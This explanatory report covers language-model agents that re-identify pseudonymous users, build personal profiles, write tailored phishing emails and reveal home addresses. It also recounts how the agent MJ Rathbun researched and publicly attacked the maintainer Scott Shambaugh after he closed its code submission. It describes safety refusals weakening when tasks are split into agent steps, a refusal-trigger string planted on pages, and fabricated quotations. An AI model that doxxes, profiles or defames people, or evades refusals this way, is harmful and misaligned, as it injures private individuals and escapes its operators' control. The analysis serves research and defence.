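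The rival can probably get a false page into the results at least as easily. Guerra and colleagues had to assume that someone had given the user an invented term to search for, whereas the homeowner will search for the roofer's name anyway. The rival still needs a page that search engines list, but a comment on an established local forum would be enough. This is harder if the roofer has a common name, because the same search also returns pages about other people.

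The clearest parallel with judging people is the models' lack of prior knowledge. They were easiest to fool about restaurants, where they had no settled view of which names to expect, and they know even less about a roofer in one town. The laboratory test mixed three fabricated results with seven others, but three fabricated pages could be most of what a search for the roofer returns. If models also invent wider support for claims about people, they could turn one rival's post into "several customers report".

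The main difficulty in applying these results to accusations is that all the researchers except Guerra and colleagues tried to get something recommended. Guerra and colleagues planted invented facts and conspiracies and counted how often their pages appeared. Models may be more careful about accusing a named person than about suggesting a restaurant, and the poor results for conspiracy questions hint at this. But an accusation also needs to achieve less. An attacker promoting a brand has to get the model to choose it over its competitors, whereas the roofer could lose a job if the answer merely sounds doubtful. The partial shifts that Chen and colleagues recorded in failed attacks would often be enough for that.

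A cautious model may be no safer for the person being judged. Claude Sonnet 4.6 endorsed none of the planted brands in that study, but it was also the model that rejected legitimate software add-ons. The same caution could lead it to advise against an honest man with a thin record.

The kind of harm also differs. *AI Gossip* (2025), a philosophical paper, describes an employer who asks a chatbot about a job applicant and rejects the applicant after a negative answer. It also argues that chatbots could pass such claims along without any person noticing. The paper offers no measurements, but the employer's decision is realistic, and the applicant might never learn the reason for it. AI agents can also write false pages. One published an article attacking the programmer Scott Shambaugh in the same month as Germain's test.

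The countermeasures change the most. Requiring four pages to agree would remove nearly everything about the roofer, true or false, and limiting the model to what it learned in training would leave nothing. Losing two-thirds of the good recommendations makes a shopping service useless, but losing a similar share of true accusations might be acceptable. A chatbot could mention a single favourable review but leave out a single uncorroborated charge of fraud. This would protect an honest roofer from one malicious post, but also a dishonest roofer whose only victim had written about him.

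None of these studies tested such a rule. Researchers could use Luo and Chen's method to test it without harming anyone. They would save sets of real search results about tradespeople, replace every name with an invented one, add a false complaint to some sets, and count how often the model's advice changes.

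## Agents that identify, profile and target people from public pages

An agent can also harm someone when every page it reads is accurate and its conclusion is correct. Suppose a customer complains about a roofer on a local forum under a pseudonym, and the roofer wants to find out who she is. He has her other posts, none of which name her, and an agent that can search the web. If the agent identifies her, it does so without a hidden instruction, a planted page or a mistake by the model.

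Computer scientists have known for decades that a few ordinary facts can identify a person. Latanya Sweeney showed that postcode, date of birth and sex were enough to identify 87% of Americans. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb. Their method needed data in columns, such as film, score and date, whereas a language model can read ordinary posts. Before language models, someone who wrote such posts under a pseudonym was fairly safe, because identifying them took a skilled person a long time.

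### How harmless facts combine

Call the customer Nina, and say that she lives in a town of 60,000 people. Over four years her posts have mentioned that she is a midwife, that she ran a marathon last spring and that she grew up in Wales. Suppose that one person in 600 in the town is a midwife, one in 100 ran a marathon last year and one in 50 is from Wales. If these traits are independent of each other, the number of residents who would have all three by chance is

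60,000 × 1/600 × 1/100 × 1/50 = 0.02

So if the agent finds one such person, it is probably Nina. A hospital's staff page, a list of race results and an old school newsletter could each show one of the traits next to her name. None of those pages is sensitive or mentions the forum.

The traits may not be independent: if the hospital recruits many of its midwives from Wales, more people will fit. The method also fails if one of the facts is wrong. If Nina had claimed to be from Scotland to disguise herself, the agent might have found nobody, or it might have picked a Scottish colleague who also runs.

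*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which a volunteer let the researchers' agent collect public information about them. The agent followed a link from the volunteer's homepage to a social media account about hobbies. The posts came from cafés near the volunteer's workplace in one city and, at weekends, from a second city. The agent used these posts and some restaurant reviews to work out the volunteer's weekly journey, the location of the family home and the volunteer's approximate wealth. The volunteer confirmed all of it and was shocked, because no single post had revealed any of it.

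### Finding the people behind 338 accounts

The most detailed measurements of re-identification come from *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started with 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so their identities were already public. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not unmask anonymous accounts on the discussion sites they studied.

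A language model summarised each user's comments and submissions into a profile of their career, interests and demographics. The researchers then had a model remove anything that would lead a search straight to the user, such as personal websites, usernames and code repositories, and replace the names of projects the user had founded with general descriptions. The profile kept universities, locations, hobbies and technical skills. It also kept the names of colleagues and local businesses, because searching for those would not lead straight to the user.

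An agent with web search received the stripped profile and had to find the person. It searched, drew up candidates, checked them against the profile, and either named someone or abstained. It named the right person 226 times and the wrong person 25 times, and abstained on 86 profiles. Two measures summarise this. Precision is the share of the agent's answers that were right, and recall is the share of all the people whom it correctly identified:

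precision = 226 / (226 + 25) ≈ 90%

recall = 226 / 338 ≈ 67%

Each profile cost between $1 and $4 to run. Including the failures, a correct identification therefore cost about $1.50 to $6.

The agent did less well on Reddit. Among 25 people who posted in academic forums, it identified 13 and named the wrong person five times, for a precision of 72%. Among 36 people who had asked for career advice, it identified nine and made one error. Many of those users had discussed software jobs in general terms, so their posts had few distinctive details left once the direct identifiers were gone.

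Lermen and colleagues also tested the agent on people whose identities were meant to be secret. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about how they used AI. The researchers ran the agent on the 33 who had discussed their past research, and it named 11. Nine of the names appeared to be right, but the other two people had careers that contradicted the interviews. These figures are less certain than the others because a person had to judge each match without confirmed identities to check against. But this is the only one of the four tests in which the subjects had not already published the link to their own names.

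### Searching among 89,000 accounts

A stalker or an employer may instead know who someone is and want to find their secret account. To study this on a larger scale, Lermen and colleagues replaced the web-searching agent with a fixed series of steps and a fixed pool of candidates. They tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users, again after removing direct identifiers.

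A model summarised each account. Software then selected the 100 accounts whose summaries were closest in meaning to each LinkedIn profile. One model picked the most likely match from these, or none. If it picked one, a stronger model compared that account with the profile and gave a confidence score. The system reported only matches that scored above a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the reported matches more reliable but leaves more people unidentified.

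With the threshold set so that 99% of reported matches were right, the system found 45.1% of the accounts. Without the two models that compared candidates, it found 4.4%, and a method adapted from the Netflix work found 0.1%. Most of the gain at this precision therefore came from comparing candidates with models, not from finding similar text.

A larger pool makes the search harder, but only slowly. At 90% precision, recall fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. The researchers fitted a line to these results, in which N is the number of candidates:

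recall (%) ≈ 98.35 − 8.88 log₁₀ N

Recall falls by about nine percentage points with each tenfold increase in the pool of candidates. At that rate, it would be 45% with a million candidates, though nobody has tested a pool that large.

In other experiments, the researchers split each Reddit user's history into two artificial accounts and tried to match the halves. Among 9,781 people who discussed films, the system matched 3.1% of those whose halves shared one film and 48.1% of those whose halves shared ten or more, at 90% precision. When the researchers split histories by date and left a gap of a year, the system still matched about a third of users at 99% precision. A person who abandons an account and starts again under a new name may therefore still be easy to find.

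### Why real anonymity may be harder to break

Lermen and colleagues write that their edited profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. Someone who links to a LinkedIn page isn't trying to hide and has probably mentioned employers and projects freely for years. Removing the link doesn't make what they already wrote more cautious. The split Reddit accounts have a related weakness, because a person who keeps a second account for private matters may write differently on it.

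The researchers expect recall to be lower in real use, but argue that a careful attacker should not make wrong guesses more often. Even if they are right, precision can fall. The agent named the wrong person for 7.4% of the Hacker News profiles. If that rate held on harder accounts but the agent identified only 10% of them correctly, its precision would be 57% instead of 90%.

Many anonymous people may also have no matching page for an agent to find. Let π be the share of accounts that do have a match among the candidates. TPR is the share of those that the system matches correctly, FMR is the share of those that it matches to the wrong person, and FPIR is the share of accounts without any match for which it names someone anyway. Then

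precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

As in the earlier calculation about hostile people, even a tiny FPIR can produce more false matches than true ones when π is small.

The paper nevertheless reports that the system kept a recall of at least 9% at 90% precision when only one account in 10,000 had a match. This deserves scepticism because it requires an FPIR of no more than about one in a million, and the researchers had only 5,000 unmatchable accounts to measure it with. The result must therefore rest on finding no false matches among those 5,000, which is also compatible with a true FPIR of up to about 0.06%. At that rate, precision would be about 1.5%.

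The models were probably trained on Hacker News and Reddit, so they may have identified some users from memory. But giving them more time to reason improved the results, which suggests that they did not rely on memory alone.

### Identification that nobody asked for

An agent may also identify someone while doing an ordinary task. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built pairs of small invented tables, for example one of identified customers and one of anonymous records. Each table had ten rows, and exactly one person appeared in both. In one version of the test, the user asked a harmless business question, such as whether customers who write reviews also spend more.

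Claude 4.5 still linked the anonymous record to the identified person in 46 of 60 cases. OpenAI's o4-mini did so in 24 and GPT-5 in 8. When the user asked for the overlap directly, without naming anyone, Claude 4.5 found it in 55 cases and GPT-5 in 51. Matching ten rows against ten is far easier than searching the web, and the business question required the model to compare the tables anyway. But the same thing could happen to Nina if the roofer asks an agent only to summarise his bad reviews and it adds who probably wrote them.

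Other tests in the same paper used real data. In 2006 the internet company AOL released millions of its users' searches with the names removed. Ko and colleagues gave 40 of these search histories to a Gemini agent with web access, and it identified ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public sources. They had chosen histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests, so the one-in-four success rate doesn't apply to search histories in general. Identifying the person behind a history also links them to any searches in it about illness, debt or a family crisis.

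The agent got much less from conversations with ChatGPT. From 30 conversations with the names masked, it identified one person, who belonged to a group of at most 12 possible users. Most of the other conversations contained too few clues to narrow the search beyond a broad group.

Ko and colleagues also repeated the Netflix attack, with 1,000 users and no web access. Given only two slightly inaccurate ratings, GPT-5 identified the right user 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the original method. Claude 4.5 was right 53% of the time, but its results varied widely between runs. The models had only general instructions in plain English, whereas experts had to design and tune the original method.

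### From a name to a profile

Someone who knows a person's name can use an agent to build a profile of them. *Profiling for Pennies* tested this on 30 first authors from a computer science conference, who had agreed to take part. The agent started with each person's name and main affiliation. It searched, recorded what it found, looked for gaps in the profile and wrote new queries to fill them. People then checked every item.

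| Who compiled the profile | Facts per person | Accurate | Minutes | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 | 3% |
| Agent with GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 | 30% |
| Agent with GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 | 3% |
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 | – |

A profile by the Gemini version cost less than $3. According to the paper's summary, the agent is more than 90% accurate within ten minutes, but only the GPT-4o version achieved both in this test. The human experts found far fewer facts but made no errors, while the Gemini version's profiles contained about seven false statements each and the GPT-4.1 version's about 21. Part of the gap in the number of facts may come from how finely the agent divided its findings.

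Academics leave unusually full records online, so the researchers repeated the test with 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations. The agent, using GPT-4.1, found about 68 facts per person in six minutes, and the volunteers judged 92% of them accurate. Three-quarters of the volunteers discovered information that someone had published without their consent.

Ordinary chatbots did much worse than the purpose-built agent. When asked directly, with search and reasoning turned on, Gemini 2.5 Pro got fewer than 4% of its facts right. GPT-4o got 92% right with the same features but found only nine facts per person. A model asked for a profile may therefore reveal accurate private details about someone or mostly invent them, depending on the software around it.

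### Contact details and personalised phishing

Phishing emails trick people into clicking a link or giving up a password, and a profile lets the sender tailor the email to one recipient. The sender first needs the recipient's email address. In *When LLMs Go Online*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2024) asked agents to find the computer science professors at ten universities. An agent using GPT-4o named 570 and found email addresses for 95.9% of them, office addresses for 91.2% and phone numbers for 71.4%. The researchers asked for each detail five times and counted it as found if any answer was right, so a single attempt would do somewhat worse. A simpler agent that used only search results took about nine seconds and cost about two cents per person.

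The same team had agents write social media posts in the names of 50 professors. When GPT-4o had full web access, a panel of three language models rated 93.9% of its posts recommending AI research as authentic. Human reviewers who checked a sample mostly agreed with the panel.

Three studies measured how people respond to emails based on web research: the one by Kim and colleagues, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), and *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues).

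| Study | Recipients | What they expected | What counted as a click | AI emails based on web research | Comparison emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 60 people in 25 organisations | To rate AI-written emails | Saying they would click | 27% for Claude's general email, up to 47% for other versions | Fewer or equal clicks without web search |
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 volunteers | Targeted marketing | A real click | 54% | 12% for adapted spam, 54% for an expert's email |
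| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 university staff | A phishing exercise | A real click | 10.0% | About 4% for generic emails, 24.2% for personal emails written by hand |

The results in the fifth column can't be ranked against each other, because the three studies differed in their methods and participants. Kim and colleagues surveyed people instead of sending them emails, and what people say they would do with an email is a poor guide to what they do in a busy inbox. The volunteers in the second study had signed up to receive targeted emails in return for a $5 gift card and had told the researchers their field of work, so they had good reason to open a relevant message. The university staff in the third study had just received training material and an instruction to delete anything suspicious, and most had not volunteered.

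Heiding and colleagues divided their volunteers into four groups of about 25, so the 12% figure for spam represents three people, and the 54% figure could easily be 20 points too high or too low. Everyone in the human expert's group received the same email, which offered a research collaboration. It did as well as emails that an AI wrote individually after researching each recipient. The experiment therefore shows that a well-aimed email beats ordinary spam, but not that the web research made the difference. The research may still have helped, since about 40% of those who received AI-written emails mentioned personalisation as a reason for trusting them, compared with about 20% of those who received the expert's email.

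Czybik and colleagues provide the best evidence. They searched the web for each employee's email address, then used small models running on their own computer to write a profile and an email, at a total cost of about three cents per person. They conclude that personalisation nearly tripled the click rate, but this probably overstates the effect, because everyone who received a personalised email had public information online, while most of those who received a generic one did not. Among the few hundred people with public information who received a generic email, the click rate averaged about 6%, ranging from 3.3% to 7.6% depending on the email and how much information about them was online. This suggests that personalisation somewhat less than doubled the rate.

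The people with the most information online were the least likely to click on the personal emails, at 6.3% compared with more than 12% for everyone else. When given long profiles, the models tended to write vague emails that strayed from the person's actual work. A senior researcher who used the same kind of public information and spent seven minutes on each email got 24 clicks from 99 people. Better models therefore have considerable room to improve on the models' 10%, and the models in this study were already small when the researchers chose them.

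### Chatbots and home addresses

Doxxing means exposing someone's private details without their consent. A home address is often all a stalker or harasser needs. In December 2025, *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, by Harrison Dupré, reported a test of the free version of Grok. The reporters entered the names of 33 people who were not public figures, usually with little more than the word "address". Grok gave the current home address of ten, a former address of seven and a work address of four, and it refused once.

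Grok often added phone numbers, email addresses and relatives' names that the reporters had not asked for. In about a dozen cases, it gave details of other people instead, often as a list of people with similar names, which could lead a violent person to a stranger's home. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined comparable requests. xAI did not reply to the reporters' questions.

The test followed a more public case, which Wilkins had described days earlier in *Grok Appears to Have Doxxed Dave Portnoy's Home Address*. Grok apparently posted the address of Portnoy, who founded the sports media company Barstool Sports, after he shared a photograph of his vandalised lawn. The OECD's *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classes Grok's disclosures as actual harm rather than a risk. The entry draws on press coverage, so it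 doesn't independently confirm the test.

At least some of the addresses came from data brokers. Sherman (2026), in *Dear Chatbots*, noticed that one was named as a source in the published screenshots. These companies copy public records that once sat in local government offices, link them to names and sell access for a few dollars or less. Grok had therefore revealed nothing strictly secret, but broker sites are cluttered and hard to use. Grok searched them, compared the results with workplace pages and social media, and presented one answer for free.

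In January 2026 Sherman also asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI whether they could provide someone's home address, and all four refused. This was a weak test because he didn't name anyone for them to look up. When he asked where else he might find an address, Gemini named several people-search sites. ChatGPT at first described only the kinds of places to look, but listed ten data brokers when he asked for them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models since, so neither test shows what their chatbots do now.

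### When models refuse

A model that refuses to give out an address may still research a person as part of a longer task. In *Profiling for Pennies*, how often Gemini 2.5 Pro refused depended on the product and the form of the request. It refused 70% of direct requests for a profile when it could not search the web, but none when it could. Google's Deep Research, built on the same model, refused every time. Inside the researchers' own agent, the model refused in only 3% of cases.

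Kim and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in 2024. Gemini 1.5 Flash refused to collect contact details with or without web access. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to write emails asking for passwords or money when they had no web access, but usually complied when they did. Heiding and colleagues never received a refusal when they asked models to research their targets. They suspected that developers' safety training works less well when a model is acting as an agent. Another likely reason is that looking someone up is usually innocent, as when the homeowner checks a roofer.

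Operators can add an instruction against identifying people, but its effect depends on how much of the task the model is given at once. Ko and colleagues put one in the system prompt of their table test. When a user asked about a named target, Claude 4.5's success rate fell from 98% to 3%, and GPT-5's from 85% to 2%. Claude also became much less useful, completing 45% of its tasks, down from 99%, while GPT-5's completion rate fell by five points. In *Profiling for Pennies*, a similar instruction had almost no effect. The agent in that paper splits its work into small steps, such as judging whether a search result is relevant, and no single step looks like an attempt to profile someone.

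Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about refusals because their system consists of summarising, searching and ranking, which are among the most common things people ask a model to do. A company would be more likely to notice misuse if it looked at a customer's requests together, but an attacker can run a downloadable model on a private computer, as Czybik and colleagues did, and no company would see the requests.

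The people being profiled can do even less to protect themselves. *Profiling for Pennies* tested whether they could put instructions or false data for AI systems on their own pages, much as Kevin Roose did to improve his reputation. This disrupted the agent in at most 0.23% of attempts. Deleting the original pages works better, but people have to know a page exists before they can ask for its removal. Some volunteers used the agent's report to get publishers to remove material.

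### What changes when the work costs a few dollars

A common reply to this research is that human investigators could always do the same. Lermen and colleagues largely agree, writing that their models use clues a skilled investigator would recognise. People also did parts of the job better in the studies that included them. The human experts in *Profiling for Pennies* made no errors, and the researcher who wrote phishing emails by hand got more than twice the models' click rate.

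The reply is strongest for a single determined attacker. Someone obsessed with one person will spend a weekend searching, and a data broker will often sell that person's address. An agent saves the attacker time but may not change the outcome.

Agents make it affordable to target people whom nobody would have spent a weekend investigating. In the phishing study by Czybik and colleagues, AI-written emails cost about 30 cents per click. Handwritten ones cost about $15 per click at an assumed wage of $30 an hour, or 50 times as much. Re-identification probably shows a similar gap, although Lermen and colleagues did not time human investigators and only estimate that the work could take hours. If a company wanted to unmask 10,000 anonymous critics, an investigator spending two hours on each would need ten years of full-time work, while the agent would cost $10,000 to $40,000. At the error rate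 from the Hacker News test, the agent would also name the wrong person about 740 times, and a company spending so little on each critic would not check the results.

A large investigation carried out by people needs many investigators, any of whom might refuse, ask what the names are for, or tell a journalist. Using an agent removes most of these chances for someone to stop the investigation. An agent may not even need a person to choose the target. The agent that wrote the article attacking Scott Shambaugh in February 2026 had first gathered details about him.

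Because the main change is in scale, some of the more promising remedies would limit scale. Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites restrict bulk exports and limit how fast a program can download users' posts. These limits would slow down a company trying to unmask all its critics, but not the roofer, who needs only Nina's posts.

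## An AI agent researches and attacks a programmer who refused its code, February 2026

In February 2026, the volunteer programmer Scott Shambaugh closed a code submission from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then looked up his record and published an article accusing him of prejudice. It had a GitHub account and a blog, and its operator had told it to use both. Bing Chat, which had threatened people three years earlier, had no tools to act on its threats.

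Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that people download about 130 million times a month. Shambaugh (2026) explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that coding agents had brought the project a surge of poor submissions, so the maintainers required a human to be involved in any new code and to show that they understood it. The project publishes its policy on generative AI, as Larson (2026) notes in *Automated public shaming of open source maintainers*, so the agent's operator could have read it.

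MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, software that turns a language model into an agent on its owner's computer. The owner can connect any model, and no central server stands between the owner and the agent, according to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026). A text file called SOUL.md describes the agent's personality, and the agent can edit it.

### The closed request

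Shambaugh had found a small way to speed up matplotlib by using a faster equivalent of one function that combines arrays of numbers. He measured the gain and posted the task as a "good first issue", a label for easy jobs that teach newcomers how a project works. Writing it up took him longer than making the change would have.

The agent submitted code for the task on 10 February. Its blog post about the attempt, Rathbun's *First Open Source Contribution* (2026), describes a script that replaced all 52 uses of the old function across 20 files. Matplotlib's automatic checks failed almost immediately, because the two functions treat some arrays differently. The agent then limited the change to three places it had found to be safe.

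Shambaugh closed the request because the task was for human contributors. Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), the agent's log of what followed, includes commands under the heading "Research the target". One fetched Shambaugh's GitHub profile and another searched for everything he had submitted to matplotlib. Shambaugh says the agent also looked for personal information elsewhere on the web, though the commands in the log cover only GitHub.

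The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words on its blog under the title "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story" and linked to it on the closed request. In the comment with the link, the agent told Shambaugh to "judge the code, not the coder" (Willison, 2026). In its log, it listed "research is weaponizable" as one of its lessons.

### True findings and an invented motive

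The agent's findings on GitHub appear to be accurate. Shambaugh had contributed at least seven performance improvements to matplotlib, including one of 25%, and he had closed the agent's pull request without a technical review. In the log, the agent summed up its charge of hypocrisy as "his 25% speedup merged, my 36% speedup closed".

But the two percentages refer to different pieces of code, and neither affected the decision. A commenter on the forum Lemmy, nimble, pointed out that the agent took the 36% from the original write-up of the task, which Shambaugh wrote. The write-up gave two measurements of the fall in running time, 24% and 36% (from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds), and the agent used the larger. Shambaugh also didn't break his own rule by submitting improvements, because he is a human who can explain his code.

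According to the log, the agent then claimed that Shambaugh had acted from "ego and insecurity" because AI threatened him. A GitHub history contains no evidence of that, and the project's policy was enough to explain what he did. The accurate details about his past contributions probably made the accusation more persuasive, since readers could verify them.

The article was also selective about the code. According to an extract in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, it began by saying that Shambaugh had closed the request "Not because it was wrong. Not because it broke anything." He had not closed it for those reasons, but the agent's first version had failed the project's checks. Shambaugh says the article also contained factual errors. Nobody has reported that a hidden instruction or planted page influenced the article, so the agent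 mainly drew a bad conclusion from true evidence.

Some people have defended the agent's complaint about the policy. John, a reader of Shambaugh's blog, argued that a human would also resent losing time on a rejected submission, and that a technical reason would have avoided the quarrel. The maintainers later found one, deciding that the speed gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worthwhile. Shambaugh answers that the task existed to teach someone, and that teaching is wasted on an agent that won't stay with the project. People can reasonably disagree about the policy, but Shambaugh's decision to follow it isn't evidence of a character flaw.

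### How autonomous was the agent?

The agent published an apology soon afterwards. On 12 February it also published a milder post, *Navigating Open Source as an AI Assistant* (Rathbun, 2026), about working on projects where some people did not want it. The article attacking Shambaugh stayed online.

Shambaugh extracted the account's activity from GitHub with help from a reader, Robert Lehmann. The account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, from the evening of Tuesday 10 February to the morning of Friday 13 February. The article came 8 hours into this 59-hour stretch. Shambaugh considers this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. The pattern makes it very unlikely that a person was doing all the work by hand, but the record would look the same if someone had sent the agent a one-line order to attack him.

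The operator contacted Shambaugh anonymously about six days after the article appeared and called the project a "social experiment", as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also reports. The agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software. It ran on an isolated virtual machine and switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did.

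The operator claimed to have given the agent very little guidance, usually in replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its code, a typical reply was "you respond, dont ask me". After the article drew criticism, the operator told the agent to "act more professional". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the article before it appeared. The operator's statement includes the line "I did tell it what to say", but the context shows that the operator almost certainly left out a "not".

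Even on this account, the agent was partly following instructions. The operator had told it to blog frequently, document its dealings on GitHub and answer people without asking first. These instructions made a post about the rejection likely and meant that nobody would review it, but the operator denies having chosen to make it a personal attack.

The operator also released the agent's SOUL.md file, which Shambaugh published in full. The file calls the agent a "scientific programming God" and tells it to have strong opinions, to defend free speech and not to let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you". It doesn't tell the agent to harm anyone and contains none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

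Some of the file's lines contain human-looking mistakes, such as "Your" for "You're", while others read like AI writing. The operator did not know when two of the more combative lines were added. The agent may have added them, perhaps after spending time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. But the operator had a reason to play down their part in writing the file.

The file fits the article's tone but only partly explains the attack. It also required brevity, and its "only real rule" was not to be an asshole or leak private information. A 1,100-word attack on a volunteer is hard to reconcile with either instruction.

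Shambaugh published his own estimates of what happened:

| Explanation | Shambaugh's estimate |
|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the article without the operator's direction or approval | 75% |
| The operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it | 20% |
| A person wrote the article, or prompted a chatbot for it by hand, and posed as an agent | 5% |

He therefore put the chance that a human was behind the attack at 25%. These are one person's judgements, and much of his evidence counts only against the least likely explanation. The speed of the work, the AI-sounding prose and the 59 hours of activity all suggest that software wrote and posted the article, but they give little indication of whether the operator told it to.

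On that question, Shambaugh relies partly on the operator's denial and on the agent's comments that it received guidance only after the incident. He also points out that the agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd for a troll. This evidence is weaker, because the operator had an obvious motive to deny involvement and the agent's comments are generated text. Shambaugh acknowledges that the operator could have made up the statement and the SOUL.md file.

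Another reader, Daniele Salvatore Albano, runs an agent that trades cryptocurrency and has its own blog. He said he woke on Valentine's Day to find that it had published a piece about its relationship with its portfolio. If his account is right, agents do publish strange articles without being asked, although writing a whimsical post is very different from researching and attacking someone.

Sceptics need only show that nobody can rule out a person having prompted the attack. Willison thought it looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do on its own, but noted that it would be trivial to prompt one to do it. Daniel Feenberg, commenting on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), argued that nobody can know the agent was autonomous without seeing the prompt. 404 Media called it an "alleged AI agent" and recalled that much of the supposed AI activity on Moltbook was clearly human. Because the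 article was so unlike the rest of the blog, a reader called Évelyne suspected that the operator had taken the rejection personally and was role-playing through the agent.

The full record may no longer exist. The operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026). If the agent did switch between companies' models, any logs each company kept would cover only part of its work.

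Shambaugh argues that whether the operator ordered the attack matters less than people think, because easy harassment on demand and software that attacks people unasked are both dangerous. That is true for the victim, but the difference matters for prevention. Requiring the operator to approve every post would probably have stopped an attack the operator didn't want, but an operator who had ordered one would have approved it.

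### The article as a source for other systems

Shambaugh worried that a future employer might ask a chatbot to review his job application, and that it would find the article and describe him as prejudiced. The experiments with planted pages make this plausible, particularly if the chatbot retrieves the accusation but not his reply.

People's verdicts seem to have depended on which account they read first. Shambaugh estimated, without counting, that a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog instead of his own post or the full discussion on GitHub. However, Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* found the agent's article fairly unconvincing. Another OpenClaw agent took Shambaugh's side after reading his version, in a comment that its owner posted under his second post.

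Many AI systems could not access Shambaugh's version because his blog blocks AI programs from collecting its pages. He tried to turn the block off but couldn't work out how. The agent's article was on an open site, so a chatbot could retrieve the accusation directly but might find only press reports of his reply.

When Shambaugh asked several chatbots to research the affair, they often broke off the conversation. He thought their safety filters had reacted to a sensitive subject. Two readers, Kim Bruning and Boxo McFoxo, suggested another cause, at least for Claude. Anthropic's models refuse to continue when they read a certain string of characters, which developers can use to test how their software handles a refusal. People had posted this string all over the agent's GitHub pages, so Claude would stop when it read them.

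The two readers' explanation is specific and plausible, but neither reported testing it, and it would not explain refusals by other companies' models. If it is right, anyone who can comment on a page can stop Claude from researching the person the page is about. This could protect Shambaugh from the agent's accusations, but it could also keep Claude from reading his defence. Someone also posted the string in the comments under his second post.

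On 13 February Ars Technica published a report on the affair with several invented quotations attributed to Shambaugh's blog. In one, he supposedly warned that inaccurate content could become part of "a persistent public record". The site withdrew the report, and on 15 February Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) admitted that an AI tool had fabricated the quotations.

Shambaugh guessed that a chatbot could not open his blog and made up plausible quotations instead. The reporter, Benj Edwards, said he had been working in bed with a fever and had used an experimental tool based on Claude Code to extract exact quotations, according to Briefly's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*. Ars Technica later dismissed him, as Futurism's *Drawing Lines* confirmed. Bing Chat had been hostile to Edwards in 2023.

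The invented quotations resembled things Shambaugh believed and were not hostile, but they were still false statements about him in a publication that people and search engines treat as more reliable than an agent's blog. Readers had little reason to doubt them. Shambaugh caught the error quickly because he read the report and knew what he had written.

Shambaugh was also unusually well placed to respond to the agent's article. He knew how OpenClaw agents worked, so he didn't mistake the article for the work of an obsessive person who might hurt him. He had already removed his details from data brokers' sites, and he had time to write a long reply the same day. He thought his reply had worked "for now", but that the next thousand targets would not be ready.

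### Proposed remedies

Shambaugh thought the response to the false quotations showed accountability working. Ars Technica had a named reporter, an editor and readers whose trust it needed, and it corrected the record within days. Nobody could put similar pressure on MJ Rathbun. He therefore called for rules on identifying AI agents, tracing their owners and holding operators liable, and said platforms should have to enforce them.

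MJ Rathbun's website already said that it was an AI agent, which is how Shambaugh knew to close its request, so labeling the account as an AI would not have prevented this attack. Knowing who owned the agent would have been more useful, but *Online harassment is entering its AI era* reports that experts warn there is no reliable way to trace a misbehaving agent to its owner.

The main obstacle, as Shambaugh recognized, is that no AI company can enforce such rules on models running on private computers. But an agent that publishes or submits code usually needs an account on someone else's platform, and the platform could require a verified owner. This would reduce privacy for people who have good reasons to contribute anonymously, since a platform can't easily tell them from agents.

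Platforms would also have to limit how many agents one person can register. On Moltbook, security researchers found about 88 agents for every human owner, and one researcher showed that a single agent could create hundreds of thousands of accounts.

Holding the operator liable makes intuitive sense. Feenberg compared an AI system to a typewriter, which can't take responsibility for what someone produces with it. Another reader, Garrett, compared it to a child whose parent has to pay for the damage. The typewriter comparison works well if the operator ordered the attack, but the child comparison fits better if the operator merely failed to supervise the agent. A law would have to specify how much supervision is enough.

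MJ Rathbun's account also objected, arguing that an employer can retrain or dismiss a worker, whereas an operator can do little beyond adding a note to the system prompt. It added that its operator had given guidance only after the incident. Shambaugh found the comment confused but thought it explained the underlying problem well. It is a weak defence of the operator, who could have shut the agent down, blocked it from publishing or required approval for each post, but had instead told it not to ask.

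Evidence is a more serious difficulty. Shambaugh asked anyone claiming to own the agent to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would prove that the person controlled the account, but not what they had told the agent to do. To decide whether the operator ordered the attack or was negligent, a court would need the agent's logs, which the operator in this case could delete.

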